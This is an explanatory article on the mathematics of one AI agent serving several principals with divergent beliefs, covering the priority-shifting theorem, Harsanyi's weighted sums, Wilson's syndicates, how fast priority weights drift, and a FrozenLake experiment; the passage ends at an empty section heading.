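# Formal models of an AI agent serving several principals with divergent beliefs

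## What does it mean for one AI agent to serve several principals?

An AI agent is a machine or program that receives observations and chooses actions on behalf of a person or institution, called its principal. Economists use the same terms for an employee and an employer, and their principal–agent problem arises because the employee has his own wishes, which an artificial agent need not have. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that if designers could write down the right objective for an artificial agent, they could simply program it in. The difficulty with one principal is therefore finding out what that principal wants. Having several principals adds another difficulty, even for an agent that knows everything about them, because they may want different things and hold different beliefs about the world. This could happen when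 a couple buys a domestic robot together or two governments jointly build a military system.

Since 2017, a small group of researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied mathematically how one agent can serve principals with different beliefs. Their central result, the priority-shifting theorem, is that a policy that every principal would accept in advance must give more and more weight to whichever principal better predicts the agent's observations. Stating the theorem precisely requires a few concepts from decision theory.

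### Judging a policy before and after the facts

A principal's utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes better. A prior belief is the probability the principal gives to each possibility before the agent has observed anything. The principals in these models compare policies by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history of observations and past actions, so it covers even events that one principal thinks will almost never happen.

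A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal when, before anything is observed, no other policy is better for one principal by that principal's own beliefs without being worse for another by theirs. This is a low bar. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a policy of serving the first player with no regard for the second can clear it. (Critch's own definition is slightly weaker still: a policy fails only if some alternative is strictly better for both. The two definitions come apart only where one principal counts for nothing.)

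"Ex ante" means "as judged beforehand", and a bet shows why the timing matters. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Suppose each is 80 percent sure, but of different years. Each expects to gain $60 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), so both prefer betting to not betting. Once the year is checked, one of them is $100 poorer and would like to undo the bet. Both calculated correctly from their own beliefs, but the bet only moves money between them, so their joint expected gain of $120 came entirely from probabilities that cannot both be right.

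### A principal's outlook as a decision problem

The theory represents beliefs and aims together in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step, the world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, and it acts. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state and the action.

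Critch and Russell mention a web-based security system owned by several companies as a product that shared AI might make possible. Suppose two firms own such a system. The first thinks intrusions are common and the alarm catches most of them, and it fears data theft. The second thinks intrusions are rare and the alarm is mostly wrong, and it fears downtime. Each firm's outlook is a POMDP with seven parts.

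| Part | Meaning | In the example | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{A}$ | actions open to the agent | isolate a server, or leave it running | yes |
| $\mathcal{O}$ | observations it can receive | alarm, or silence | yes |
| $n$ | number of time steps | the length of the contract | yes |
| $S^j$ | possible states of the world | intruder inside, or not | no |
| $T^j$ | how states follow from states and actions | how often intruders get in | no |
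| $\Omega^j$ | how observations arise from states | how reliable the alarm is | no |
| $U^j$ | utility of a whole sequence of states | losses from theft or downtime | no |

The index $j$ marks what belongs to principal $j$. That principal's world model consists of the states, the two sets of probabilities, and a starting probability for each state. Because the firms share the actions, the observations and the number of steps, any policy that could run in one POMDP could run in the other. Critch and Russell call such POMDPs compatible. Each firm therefore scores the same policy by its own probabilities and its own utility. The firms agree on what counts as an alarm, but disagree about how often it will ring and what it means when it does.

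### Harsanyi's theorem

For principals who share their beliefs, the economist John Harsanyi had already supplied an answer. As Critch and Russell restate his theorem, when the principals have a common prior over the outcomes of every policy, a Pareto optimal policy is one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^1U^1 + w^2U^2\right], \qquad w^1, w^2 \ge 0,\quad w^1 + w^2 = 1.$$

The priority weights $w^1$ and $w^2$ are the shares of the agent's objective given to each principal's expected utility. Here, the principals set the weights once and the agent never changes them.

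This reduces the bargaining to choosing one number, the weight the agent gives the first firm relative to the second. Suppose both firms believe an alarm has a 20 percent chance of being genuine. If the agent isolates the server, the first firm gains 10 if there is an intruder and nothing otherwise, while the second loses 5 if the alarm is false and nothing otherwise. The first firm's expected gain is 2 and the second's expected loss is 4, so the agent should isolate the server exactly when the first firm's weight exceeds two thirds. Critch told the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2020 that many ways of combining preferences had once seemed distinct to him, until they turned out to be weighted sums of this kind.

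In the same interview he called shared belief a key, unstated assumption of the theorem. If the first firm puts the chance of a genuine alarm at 60 percent and the second puts it at 5 percent, there is no longer a single expectation to maximize. Critch and Russell prove that the obvious repair, computing each firm's expected utility with its own probabilities and keeping the weights fixed, is not in general Pareto optimal.

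### Shared beliefs, private preferences

Two lines of research start from this setup and relax different assumptions. One keeps the common world model but assumes the agent doesn't know what people want. With a single human, this is an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human can see. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and learns from what the human does.

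In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.52, a human working only for herself would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. If the robot initially considered every θ equally likely and assumed she was working for herself, it would conclude only that θ is above one half and make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each and lose 0.04, provided the robot interprets this as a message about θ. Since both receive the same reward, she has a reason to teach the robot and no reason to mislead it.

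Later research has advanced this single-human case considerably. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. Working with a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158, while the completed share of the structure rose from 71 to 80 percent. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also treats a single human, but one whose preferences change from one round to the next.

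Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested an extension to a group of humans with competing objectives, and Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In a multi-principal assistance game, one agent serves several people and must infer their preferences from what they do. In the version they analyze, everyone shares a single world model, with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each person has a private reward function. The agent maximizes some aggregate of these functions, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off person.

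The robot and the humans no longer share a common reward. The robot pursues the aggregate of the humans' rewards while each human pursues her own, so a human may gain by exaggerating how much she wants something. In a second paper with the same main title, published later in 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues look for conditions under which the humans stay honest. In both papers' formal models, everyone agrees about how the world behaves.

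### Open preferences, divergent beliefs

The other line of research does the reverse. It lets the principals' beliefs differ and gives the agent each principal's probabilities and utilities, so the agent doesn't have to infer them. Critch began this work with his 2017 paper and continued it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and then with Russell and Nishant Desai. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) named the framework "negotiable reinforcement learning". The name does not fit very well, because reinforcement learning normally means learning from rewards received during trials. A referee objected in the paper's 2018 NeurIPS reviews that this agent computes its actions from models it already has.

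This work had a political motive from the beginning. Critch imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, that could jointly deploy one extremely powerful AI system. If they cannot agree on its policy, each will build its own, and they may end up in an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. There would then be no shared system, and the question of whose values it should serve would be moot. *New paper*, a 2017 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, gives another reason to cooperate. On this view, whether a superhuman AI serves one group's values or another's matters little compared with whether it reliably serves anyone's.

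Pareto optimality serves that end. Each party will compare the joint plan with its best alternative to an agreement, and may walk away needlessly if the plan leaves out a gain it could have had without making the other side worse off. Critch also gave Filan a simpler reason for sharing control, which is that he thinks it is fair. But he does not recommend running the resulting policy as it stands. He told Filan that it could lead to many bad outcomes, chiefly for principals who sign up because of false beliefs.

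How much better bargains would do to prevent a race is anyone's guess. None of the three papers models the race itself, or the choice between joining and staying out. What they supply is a description of the contract that the parties would want if they did sit down together, under the following assumptions:

- The principals have common knowledge of the policy. Both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.
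- They also have common knowledge of each other's priors at the time they create the agent.
- They will settle only for a Pareto optimal policy.
- The agent has full memory, so its action can depend on everything it has observed and done. It can also toss a coin at the outset between two policies and keep to the result.
- The principals exercise no control over the agent after deployment.

Critch and Russell call the assumption about priors critical. One would expect people to change their minds somewhat on learning that the other side disagrees, and the model picks them up after this has run its course, when each knows what the other thinks and neither wishes to budge. (Critch's first paper has "posterior" where the later ones have "prior". The beliefs are the same ones, seen as the end of the bargaining or as the start of the agent's work.)

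Robert Aumann proved that reasonable people cannot disagree if they began with a common prior and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. When Filan raised this result, Critch replied that people have no common prior, because they differ in their genes and culture and had formed much of their outlook before they met. He was just as doubtful about common knowledge of a disagreement, because in his experience longer talk always uncovers some confusion about what the two sides meant. This second doubt counts against his own model, which drops the common prior but still requires common knowledge of the disagreement.

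Two of the NeurIPS referees worried that real principals may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs as precisely as the mechanism requires. One of them also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favors the other side. Because the theorem is conditional, these objections concern how often its conditions hold, not whether it is true.

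Of the model's assumptions, the absence of later control fits its motivation least well. Principals can influence the agent only while they negotiate its policy. Once the agent is running, a principal who dislikes its conduct can neither correct it nor switch it off. But two nations that co-own a military system are very unlikely to stop being involved once they sign the contract. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals usually go on living in the environment where their agent acts, and they leave that case to future work.

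## Why does Pareto optimality make the agent's priorities move?

Critch and Russell use a cake-sharing example to show why fixed weights fail. Alice and Bob own a robot that will look at a cake and then give all of it to Alice, give all of it to Bob, or split it equally between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, whatever its color. But Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green.

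### Betting on the color of a cake

If the robot halves the cake whatever it sees, Alice and Bob get 20 each. Suppose the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake if the cake is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects 27 (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0). Bob, going by his own beliefs, also expects 27. Both prefer this policy to the even split, although they know one of them will get nothing.

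A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. Let *r* be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − *r* the weight on Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, the color makes no difference to how much either of them will enjoy it. Giving everything to Alice therefore scores 30*r*, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and halving the cake scores 20. What the robot does depends on *r*:

- If *r* is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its color, and Alice expects 0.
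- If *r* is exactly 1/3, giving Bob everything and halving the cake both score 20, so the robot may let the color break the tie. It could halve a red cake and give Bob a green one, in which case Bob expects 29 and Alice 18. But no way of breaking the tie gets Alice more than 20.
- If *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake, and both expect 20.
- If *r* is exactly 2/3, Bob can expect at most 20. Above 2/3, he expects 0.

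The proof has to deal with ties because a robot might place the bet by letting color decide between tied actions. Giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob tie only when *r* is 1/2. Each then scores 15, which is less than the score for halving the cake, so the robot can't place the bet this way.

Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them with less than 27. To do better, the robot must change the weights after it sees the cake's color, multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to that color. If both weights start at 1/2, a red cake leaves Alice with 0.45 and Bob with 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 once the robot rescales them to add up to one. Since 0.9 is above 2/3, Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, her rescaled weight is 0.1, which is below 1/3, so Bob gets it.

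(In Critch's first paper and the NeurIPS paper, Alice and Bob disagree about the tint the robot's sensors will report, and not about the cake itself. The numbers are the same, so it makes no difference whether principals disagree about the world or about the instruments.)

Milder disagreement need not change what the robot does. Suppose Alice is only 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, again with equal starting weights. A red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.6, which is still below 2/3, so the robot halves the cake. Both expect to do better this way, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them (0.6 × 30) and the even split is worth 20. The weights move whenever the two predictions differ, but the robot acts differently only when a weight crosses one of the two thresholds. If the robot served two such cakes in a row, both were red, and Alice and Bob thought the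 colors independent, it would halve the first and give Alice all of the second. Her two correct predictions would put the odds in her favor at 2.25 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5), above the 2 to 1 that corresponds to the threshold of 2/3.

The two thresholds differ because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. If half a cake were worth only 15, both thresholds would be 1/2. With equal starting weights, the slightest disagreement between the principals would then make the robot bet. The more the principals dislike risk, the more they must disagree before the robot bets instead of sharing the cake.

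### Deriving the theorem

The general argument extends this to any number of time steps and any utilities. Critch told Filan that the argument is "just linear algebra" and is special only in that someone bothered to think about it.

It begins with the coin that the agent can toss at the outset. Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ with probability $p$ and policy $\pi'$ otherwise, and keeps to the result. Each principal's expected utility is then the corresponding average:

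$$\mathbb{E}^j\left[U^j;\, p\pi+(1-p)\pi'\right] = p\,\mathbb{E}^j\left[U^j;\pi\right] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}^j\left[U^j;\pi'\right]$$

This equation assumes that both principals give the coin the same odds, so even here they must share at least that belief. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with the first principal's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. If two points are attainable, so is every point on the line segment between them. The attainable points therefore form a convex set, here a polygon with no dents.

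A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this polygon. Because the edge has no dents, one can lay a ruler against it at any point so that the whole polygon is on one side of the ruler. The slope of the ruler gives a pair of weights, and the policy maximizes the weighted sum

$$w^1\,\mathbb{E}^1\left[U^1;\pi\right] + w^2\,\mathbb{E}^2\left[U^2;\pi\right].$$

The cake example has nine policies that don't involve a coin toss, since the robot has three actions for each of two colors. Five of these are corners of the upper right edge. Each is optimal for a range of starting weights:

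| Starting weight on Alice | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | halves | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | halves | 29 | 18 |
| above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

No starting weights select the policy of always halving the cake, because its point, (20, 20), lies inside the polygon.

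It may seem odd that fixed weights have reappeared, given that fixed weights were what failed. The difference is when the robot applies them. In the sum above, they multiply expectations that Alice and Bob form before anyone has seen the cake. Alice's expectation is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green, and Bob's is the reverse. So what the robot does with a red cake contributes

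$$w^1 \times 0.9 \times U^1 \;+\; w^2 \times 0.1 \times U^2$$

to the total. From the robot's point of view on seeing a red cake, the weights have shifted nine to one in Alice's favor. The rule that fails applies the original weights after the observation and leaves these probabilities out.

Over many time steps the bookkeeping is harder, because the agent's actions can affect what it observes later. Critch handles this with an imaginary coin, which is separate from the one the agent can toss. It comes up 1 with probability $w^1$ and 2 with probability $w^2$. If it comes up 1, the world behaves as the first principal believes, and the first principal's utility is the one that counts. If it comes up 2, the same holds for the second principal. The coin lands before the agent does anything and nobody ever turns it over, so the agent never sees the result. Formally, this is one POMDP made out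 of two, in which a hidden variable $B$ records how the coin fell. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ in this combined problem can expect

$$\mathbb{P}(B=1)\,\mathbb{E}^1\left[U^1;\pi\right] + \mathbb{P}(B=2)\,\mathbb{E}^2\left[U^2;\pi\right],$$

which is the same weighted sum as before. Serving two principals in a Pareto optimal way is therefore equivalent to solving a single decision problem for a single owner who is unsure about $B$.

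A good decision-maker in that position would use its observations to estimate how the coin fell. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came up $j$ is proportional to the starting probability $w^j$ times the probability that principal $j$ gave to the observations so far. This gives the priority-shifting theorem. A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights for which, at every time step $i$ and after every history $h_i$, it picks its action by maximizing

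$$\sum_j \; w^j \;\cdot\; \mathbb{P}^j\left(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\right) \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}^j\left[U^j \mid h_i;\, a_i;\, \pi_{>i}\right].$$

Each term is the product of a principal's starting weight, the probability that principal gave to the observations $o$ so far given the actions $a$ already taken, and the utility that principal expects from the next action. The symbol $\pi_{>i}$ stands for the agent's policy at later steps, which is already known when one works out an earlier choice because one solves the problem backward from the last step. The "do" marks the past actions as the agent's own choices, which are not evidence about which principal has the better world model because both principals know the policy that produced them.

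A principal's priority weight at any moment is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the agent has observed, rescaled so that all the principals' weights add up to one. With two principals, the ratio of their priority weights is the ratio of their starting weights multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the first principal gave to the observations divided by the probability the second gave to them. For the red cake, the likelihood ratio is 9.

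Three consequences follow. First, the agent keeps the two world models separate, computing what each principal would expect from an action under that principal's own beliefs. Second, if the agent reaches a history to which both principals gave zero probability, every term in the sum is zero, so the policy can do anything there and remain Pareto optimal. Third, a principal gains weight only by predicting what the agent observes. If the two firms with the shared security system expect alarms equally often but disagree about whether alarms are genuine, their priority weights will not change as long as the agent observes only alarms, however wrong one firm may be about intruders.

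If the principals differ only in what they want, they give every observation the same probability. The agent can then divide this common factor out of the sum, leaving a single expectation of $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$ with fixed weights. This is Harsanyi's formula, which Critch and Russell recover as a special case.

### Settling a bet, or finding out whose values are right

Critch explains the shifting weights as the agent settling bets between its principals, with influence over the agent as the stake. In his example, Alice is 90 percent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80 percent sure that they won't. Alice should ask for more priority if the Horsemen come and offer Bob more if they don't, and both will be pleased with the arrangement. As long as a bet that attracts both of them is still available, the policy is not Pareto optimal. He told Filan that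 the agent in effect settles one of these bets at every time step.

The theorem also determines how much weight each principal stands to gain or lose in the bet. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the Horsemen come, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 to 0.2, and Alice's weight rises to about 0.82. If they don't, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.8, and her weight falls to about 0.11. Bob's weight falls only to about 0.18 when he is wrong, because he is less certain of his prediction than Alice is of hers.

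Critch also considers taking the imaginary coin literally, so that one utility function is the correct one to pursue and the agent gradually discovers which by watching the world. He calls this "moral realism with Bayesian updating" (moral realism is the view that moral questions have objectively right answers) and admits that it is a bit unnatural. The coin is a fiction that links how the world works to what one ought to want, though there is no reason for the two to be linked. But he notes that many people feel they can settle moral questions by observing the world. If someone's mind worked like the combined decision problem, he suggests, a shift toward one set of values might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

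The two readings describe exactly the same behavior, so no experiment on the agent could tell them apart, but there is a good reason to prefer the bet. Suppose Alice and Bob had swapped their beliefs about the cake and kept their tastes. A red cake would then have shifted the weight to Bob, and on the literal reading the robot would have "learned" that Bob's values were the right ones. But the swap changes only who guessed red, not the cake or either person's tastes, so the robot can't have learned anything about values from the color.

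### When the shift is learning and when it is a transfer of power

There is one case where the language of learning fits perfectly, and that is when the principals want the same thing. Return to the two firms, and suppose that they now count the same gains and losses. Isolating a server is worth 10 to both if there is an intruder and costs both 5 if there isn't. They still have different world models:

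| | Chance of an alarm tonight | Chance that an alarm is genuine | Expected value of isolating the server after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 50% | 60% | 4 |
| Second firm | 10% | 5% | −4.25 |

When an alarm goes off, an agent that kept its weights at one half each would average 4 and −4.25, get −0.125, and leave the server running. But the first firm had considered an alarm five times as likely as the second firm had, so the weights move to 5/6 and 1/6. The weighted average becomes about 2.6, and the agent isolates the server.

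Any single owner who was undecided between the two world models would want the same. When the utilities are identical, the sum in the theorem is the expected utility of one Bayesian who initially gave each model a probability equal to its starting weight. The second firm may still believe that the agent is making a mistake, but the mistake wouldn't favor anyone, because only the agent's trust in the two forecasts has changed.

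The cake example uses the same arithmetic but gives a very different result. Alice and Bob want opposite things, and the cake's color doesn't help the robot please either of them, so a robot that belonged to only one of them would ignore it. The color matters only because they share the robot and disagree about the color. When the cake turns out to be red, Bob's wishes go from counting as much as Alice's to counting one ninth as much, even though the robot has learned nothing about how to serve either of them better.

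Most real cases would be a mixture. If the first firm again fears theft and the second fears downtime, an alarm makes the agent more inclined to believe the first firm's account of intruders, and also makes it care more about theft and less about downtime. Desai, Critch and Russell call this somewhat counterintuitive in the NeurIPS paper, since one can see why a better forecaster should get more say over the forecasts but not why it should get more say over the goals.

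An agent could instead treat the principals' beliefs and goals separately, using two independent imaginary coins rather than one. The first would decide whose world model is true and the second whose utility counts. The agent's observations would be evidence only about the first coin, so it could learn about the world without changing the balance between the principals' goals. In the cake example, with both coins fair, this agent always halves the cake. Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27, so by their own beliefs both would prefer the agent that bets. They can get the extra 7 points only by accepting the transfer of power, which may or may not be worth it.

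### Wilson's syndicates

Economists had worked on a very similar problem half a century earlier. Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (Econometrica, 1968) deals with groups whose members must make a common decision under uncertainty and then divide the proceeds. The members may differ in risk tolerance, in the probabilities they give to events, or in both. Wilson asked when such a group can act like one person, with a single group utility and a single group probability. If it can, the members could hand the decisions to a professional manager.

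The resemblance to the priority-shifting theorem is clearest in an example from Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*. Two people will share a sum of money $x$, and each values an amount of money at its logarithm. An uncertain quantity $s$ will turn out to lie somewhere between 0 and 1. The first person thinks all values equally likely (a probability density of 1), while the second thinks high values likelier (a density of $2s$). One Pareto optimal contract pays them

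$$\frac{x}{1+2s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2s\,x}{1+2s}.$$

Each person's share of the money is proportional to the probability density that person gave to the actual value of $s$. If $s$ is 1/4, the first person gets two thirds and the second gets one third. If $s$ is 1/2, they split the money evenly, and above 1/2 the second person gets more. These shares equal the priority weights that the theorem would produce from equal starting weights. The group chooses among investments as if it were one person with density $\tfrac{1}{2}+s$, the average of the two members' densities. An agent facing the imaginary coin would have the same density for $s$ before observing anything.

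This result depends on the utilities. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) show that if the second person instead values money at its square root, the group no longer behaves like an individual, although it can still share its risks in a Pareto optimal way. Wilson had claimed that a group with different beliefs acts like an individual if and only if each member's share, for any given state of the world, is a linear function of the total. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* shows that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. In its counterexample, two members have logarithmic utilities, and a third has square-root utility and holds the belief that the other two jointly act on. The third member has nothing to bet about with the pair, so the three can share in a nonlinear way and still act like an individual.

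*A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) derived a sequential policy for a syndicate, in which the group acts like an individual whose probabilities are compounded from those of its members. It did so only for a tractable special case. The theorem proved in 2017 is new in its generality, since it covers any utility function over histories, hidden states, and actions that influence what the agent will see next, but the idea that a Pareto optimal contract rewards the better forecaster is older. The surveys of related work in the three negotiable reinforcement learning papers don't mention Wilson. Critch told Filan that he had wondered why nobody proved the theorem before 2017, and guessed that the people who studied sequential decisions and the people who studied differing beliefs had not combined their subjects, though Wilson had done so in part.

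According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), Hylland and Zeckhauser, and later Mongin, showed that a group with conflicting beliefs cannot both respect its members' unanimous preferences and maximize a standard expected utility, unless one member is a dictator. The robot with the cake maximizes an expected utility and respects every preference that Alice and Bob share, and neither of them is a dictator. This doesn't contradict the result, because the robot's utility isn't standard. In the standard theory, an outcome is worth the same whatever the state of the world. With equal starting weights, Alice having the whole cake is worth 27 to the robot when the cake is red (0.9 × 30) and 3 when it is green.

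A syndicate can often avoid this shift in priorities because it has money to divide. The members settle their bets through their shares, so the manager can keep pursuing the same goal for the group. Principals who share a robot or a military system may have nothing comparable to pay each other with, in which case the agent's actions have to settle their bets.

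## How fast do the priorities move, and does one principal end up with everything?

How fast the priorities move depends on how far apart the principals' predictions are, and the direction depends on whose predictions are closer to the truth. Suppose an executive and a legislature share control of an autonomous patrol force for many days, and each day the force either detects a hostile signal or doesn't. The executive expects a signal on 30 percent of days and the legislature on 10 percent. Both believe that the days are independent and that the force's conduct doesn't affect the signals. The two principals start with equal priority weights.

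### Keeping score in log odds

A day with a hostile signal triples the executive's weight relative to the legislature's, because the executive considered the signal three times as likely (0.3 / 0.1). A quiet day multiplies this ratio by 7/9 (0.7 / 0.9). Over a month the ratio is multiplied by thirty such factors, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log odds, $\ln(w^1/w^2)$, are zero when the weights are equal. They rise by 1.10 with each signal and fall by 0.25 with each quiet day, so one signal outweighs four quiet days.

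| Signals in 30 days | Log odds | Executive's weight | Legislature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6 | +0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −3.49 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The order of the signals doesn't change the weights at the end of the month, but it does affect what the force does before then.

To find the average speed, one needs a measure of how wrong a forecast is. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $q(o)$ is the true probability of an observation and $p(o)$ is the probability a principal gave it, the divergence of the principal's model from the truth is

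$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_o q(o)\,\ln\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}.$$

This is the average amount by which the logarithm of the principal's probability falls short of the logarithm of the true one. It is zero if the principal's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. The log odds then move, on average, by

$$D(q\,\|\,p^2) - D(q\,\|\,p^1)$$

per time step, where a positive number favors the first principal. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture in economics, derives the same formula for two traders and adds that, by the law of large numbers, the actual average over a long run settles at this value.

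| True frequency of signals | Executive's divergence | Legislature's divergence | Average daily change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.1537 | +0.1537 |
| 20% | 0.0257 | 0.0444 | +0.0187 |
| 10% | 0.1163 | 0 | −0.1163 |

If the executive's forecast is right, the weights take about 30 days on average to shift from equal to 100 to 1 in its favor. The same shift toward the legislature takes about 40 days if the legislature is right. When the forecasts differ only slightly, the speed is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them. If the legislature had expected signals on 29 percent of days and the true figure had been 30 percent, the shift toward the executive would have taken more than fifty years.

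So one principal ends up with nearly all the weight if the forecasts stay fixed, their divergences differ and the agent runs for long enough. A losing principal's weight never reaches zero unless that principal gave zero probability to something that happened. But the agent's choices can stop reflecting a principal's wishes while that principal's weight is still positive, as they did once the cake-sharing robot's weights had passed a threshold.

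### When both principals are wrong

If signals come on 20 percent of days, the executive's forecast of 30 percent and the legislature's forecast of 10 percent are both off by ten points. The weights still drift toward the executive, by about 0.019 in log odds a day, because the divergence compares probabilities by their ratio. The executive's forecast is one and a half times the true frequency, while the legislature's is half of it. By this measure, the two forecasts are equally good when the true frequency is about 18.6 percent.

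A drift this small is of very little use for predicting any particular month. On a typical day, the change in the log odds differs from the average daily change by about 0.54, which is almost thirty times the drift. The accumulated drift takes about 840 days to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated random variation, and after a full year the legislature still has roughly a one in four chance of being ahead.

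In the meantime, the weights move away from the middle. With a true frequency of 20 percent, there is a 24 percent chance of eight or more signals in the first 30 days and a 12 percent chance of three or fewer. Either result gives one principal more than 95 percent of the weight. So there is a better than one in three chance that, within a month, one of two equally mistaken principals will have almost complete control, mostly by luck.

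When the true frequency is about 18.6 percent, where the two divergences are equal, the log odds have no drift, but the two sides still don't reach a lasting compromise. The log odds follow a random walk that eventually goes beyond any limit in both directions, as QuantEcon explains for its traders, so each side's share keeps swinging between almost nothing and almost everything.

The changing weights also usually make the agent's predictions worse as it gains experience. With equal weights, its combined forecast is the average of 30 and 10 percent, which is exactly right in this example. As the weights move toward the executive, the forecast moves toward 30 percent. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the same problem in models of markets, where selecting the most accurate trader destroys the accuracy the market could have gained by letting opposite biases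 cancel out. Bayesian updating is meant to find the better of two models, not a mixture that would beat both, unless someone has included that mixture among the candidates.

### Both principals expect to gain

Before the patrol begins, each principal expects its own weight to rise. A signal on the first day would bring the executive's weight to 0.75, and a quiet day would bring it to 0.4375. By its own forecast, the executive therefore expects

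$$0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.4375 \approx 0.531.$$

The legislature puts the chance of a signal at only 10 percent, so it expects the executive's weight to average about 0.469 and its own about 0.531. Over 30 days the gap widens, and each principal expects its own final weight to average about 0.89. These two expectations add up to almost 1.8, although the actual weights must add up to one.

Someone who considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right would expect no change on average. The same is true inside the combined decision problem with its imaginary coin, since nobody can expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. As in the bet over Michael Jackson's birth year, the optimism comes entirely from the conflicting beliefs, because a principal that believes its own model must expect the observations to favor that model.

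The prospect of drift therefore won't deter the parties when they negotiate. If the legislature learns that a Pareto optimal force will gradually favor whoever forecasts better, it will welcome the news, because it expects its own forecasts to be better.

### The frozen lake experiment

Desai, Critch and Russell tested how such an agent behaves in their NeurIPS paper of 2018. They used a modified version of FrozenLake, a small simulated world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid to reach a goal. The grid had two kinds of goal, one for each principal:

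- Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move goes where the agent intends.
- Principal 2 wanted the agent to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to a neighboring square it didn't intend.

The agent could see its position, so it was uncertain only about which principal had the right model. The researchers computed its policy with point-based value iteration, an approximate method that solves the problem at a sample of possible weights, in this case 331. They then ran the agent in the world described by each principal's model in turn.

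In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in favor of principal 1 by 1.25 (1 / 0.8). After eight successes in a row, the odds had grown about sixfold and the agent switched to goal 1. If the weights had started equal, that increase would have given principal 1 a weight of about 0.86.

In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered a failed move impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

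The researchers also estimated how the losing principal would judge its prospects along the way. From every position and set of weights on each path, they ran 100 simulations of the agent in the world as the losing principal believed it to be, and averaged the rewards. In the world without slipping, principal 2's estimate stayed high until the agent turned in the ninth frame, then dropped sharply. In the slippery world, principal 1 knew after one move that the agent would never go to goal 1.

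Principal 2 acted reasonably given its own model. Under that model, eight moves without a slip had only a 17 percent chance, and a single slip would have removed its rival for good. A principal can therefore lose most of its influence while its own forecast of the agent's conduct still looks reassuring.

The experiment provides only one run in each of two worlds. The theorem already determines how an exact solution must change the weights, so the runs couldn't test it. They do show that an approximate solver reproduces the pattern, and they illustrate how the shift looks to the principal who is losing priority.

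### What a zero probability costs

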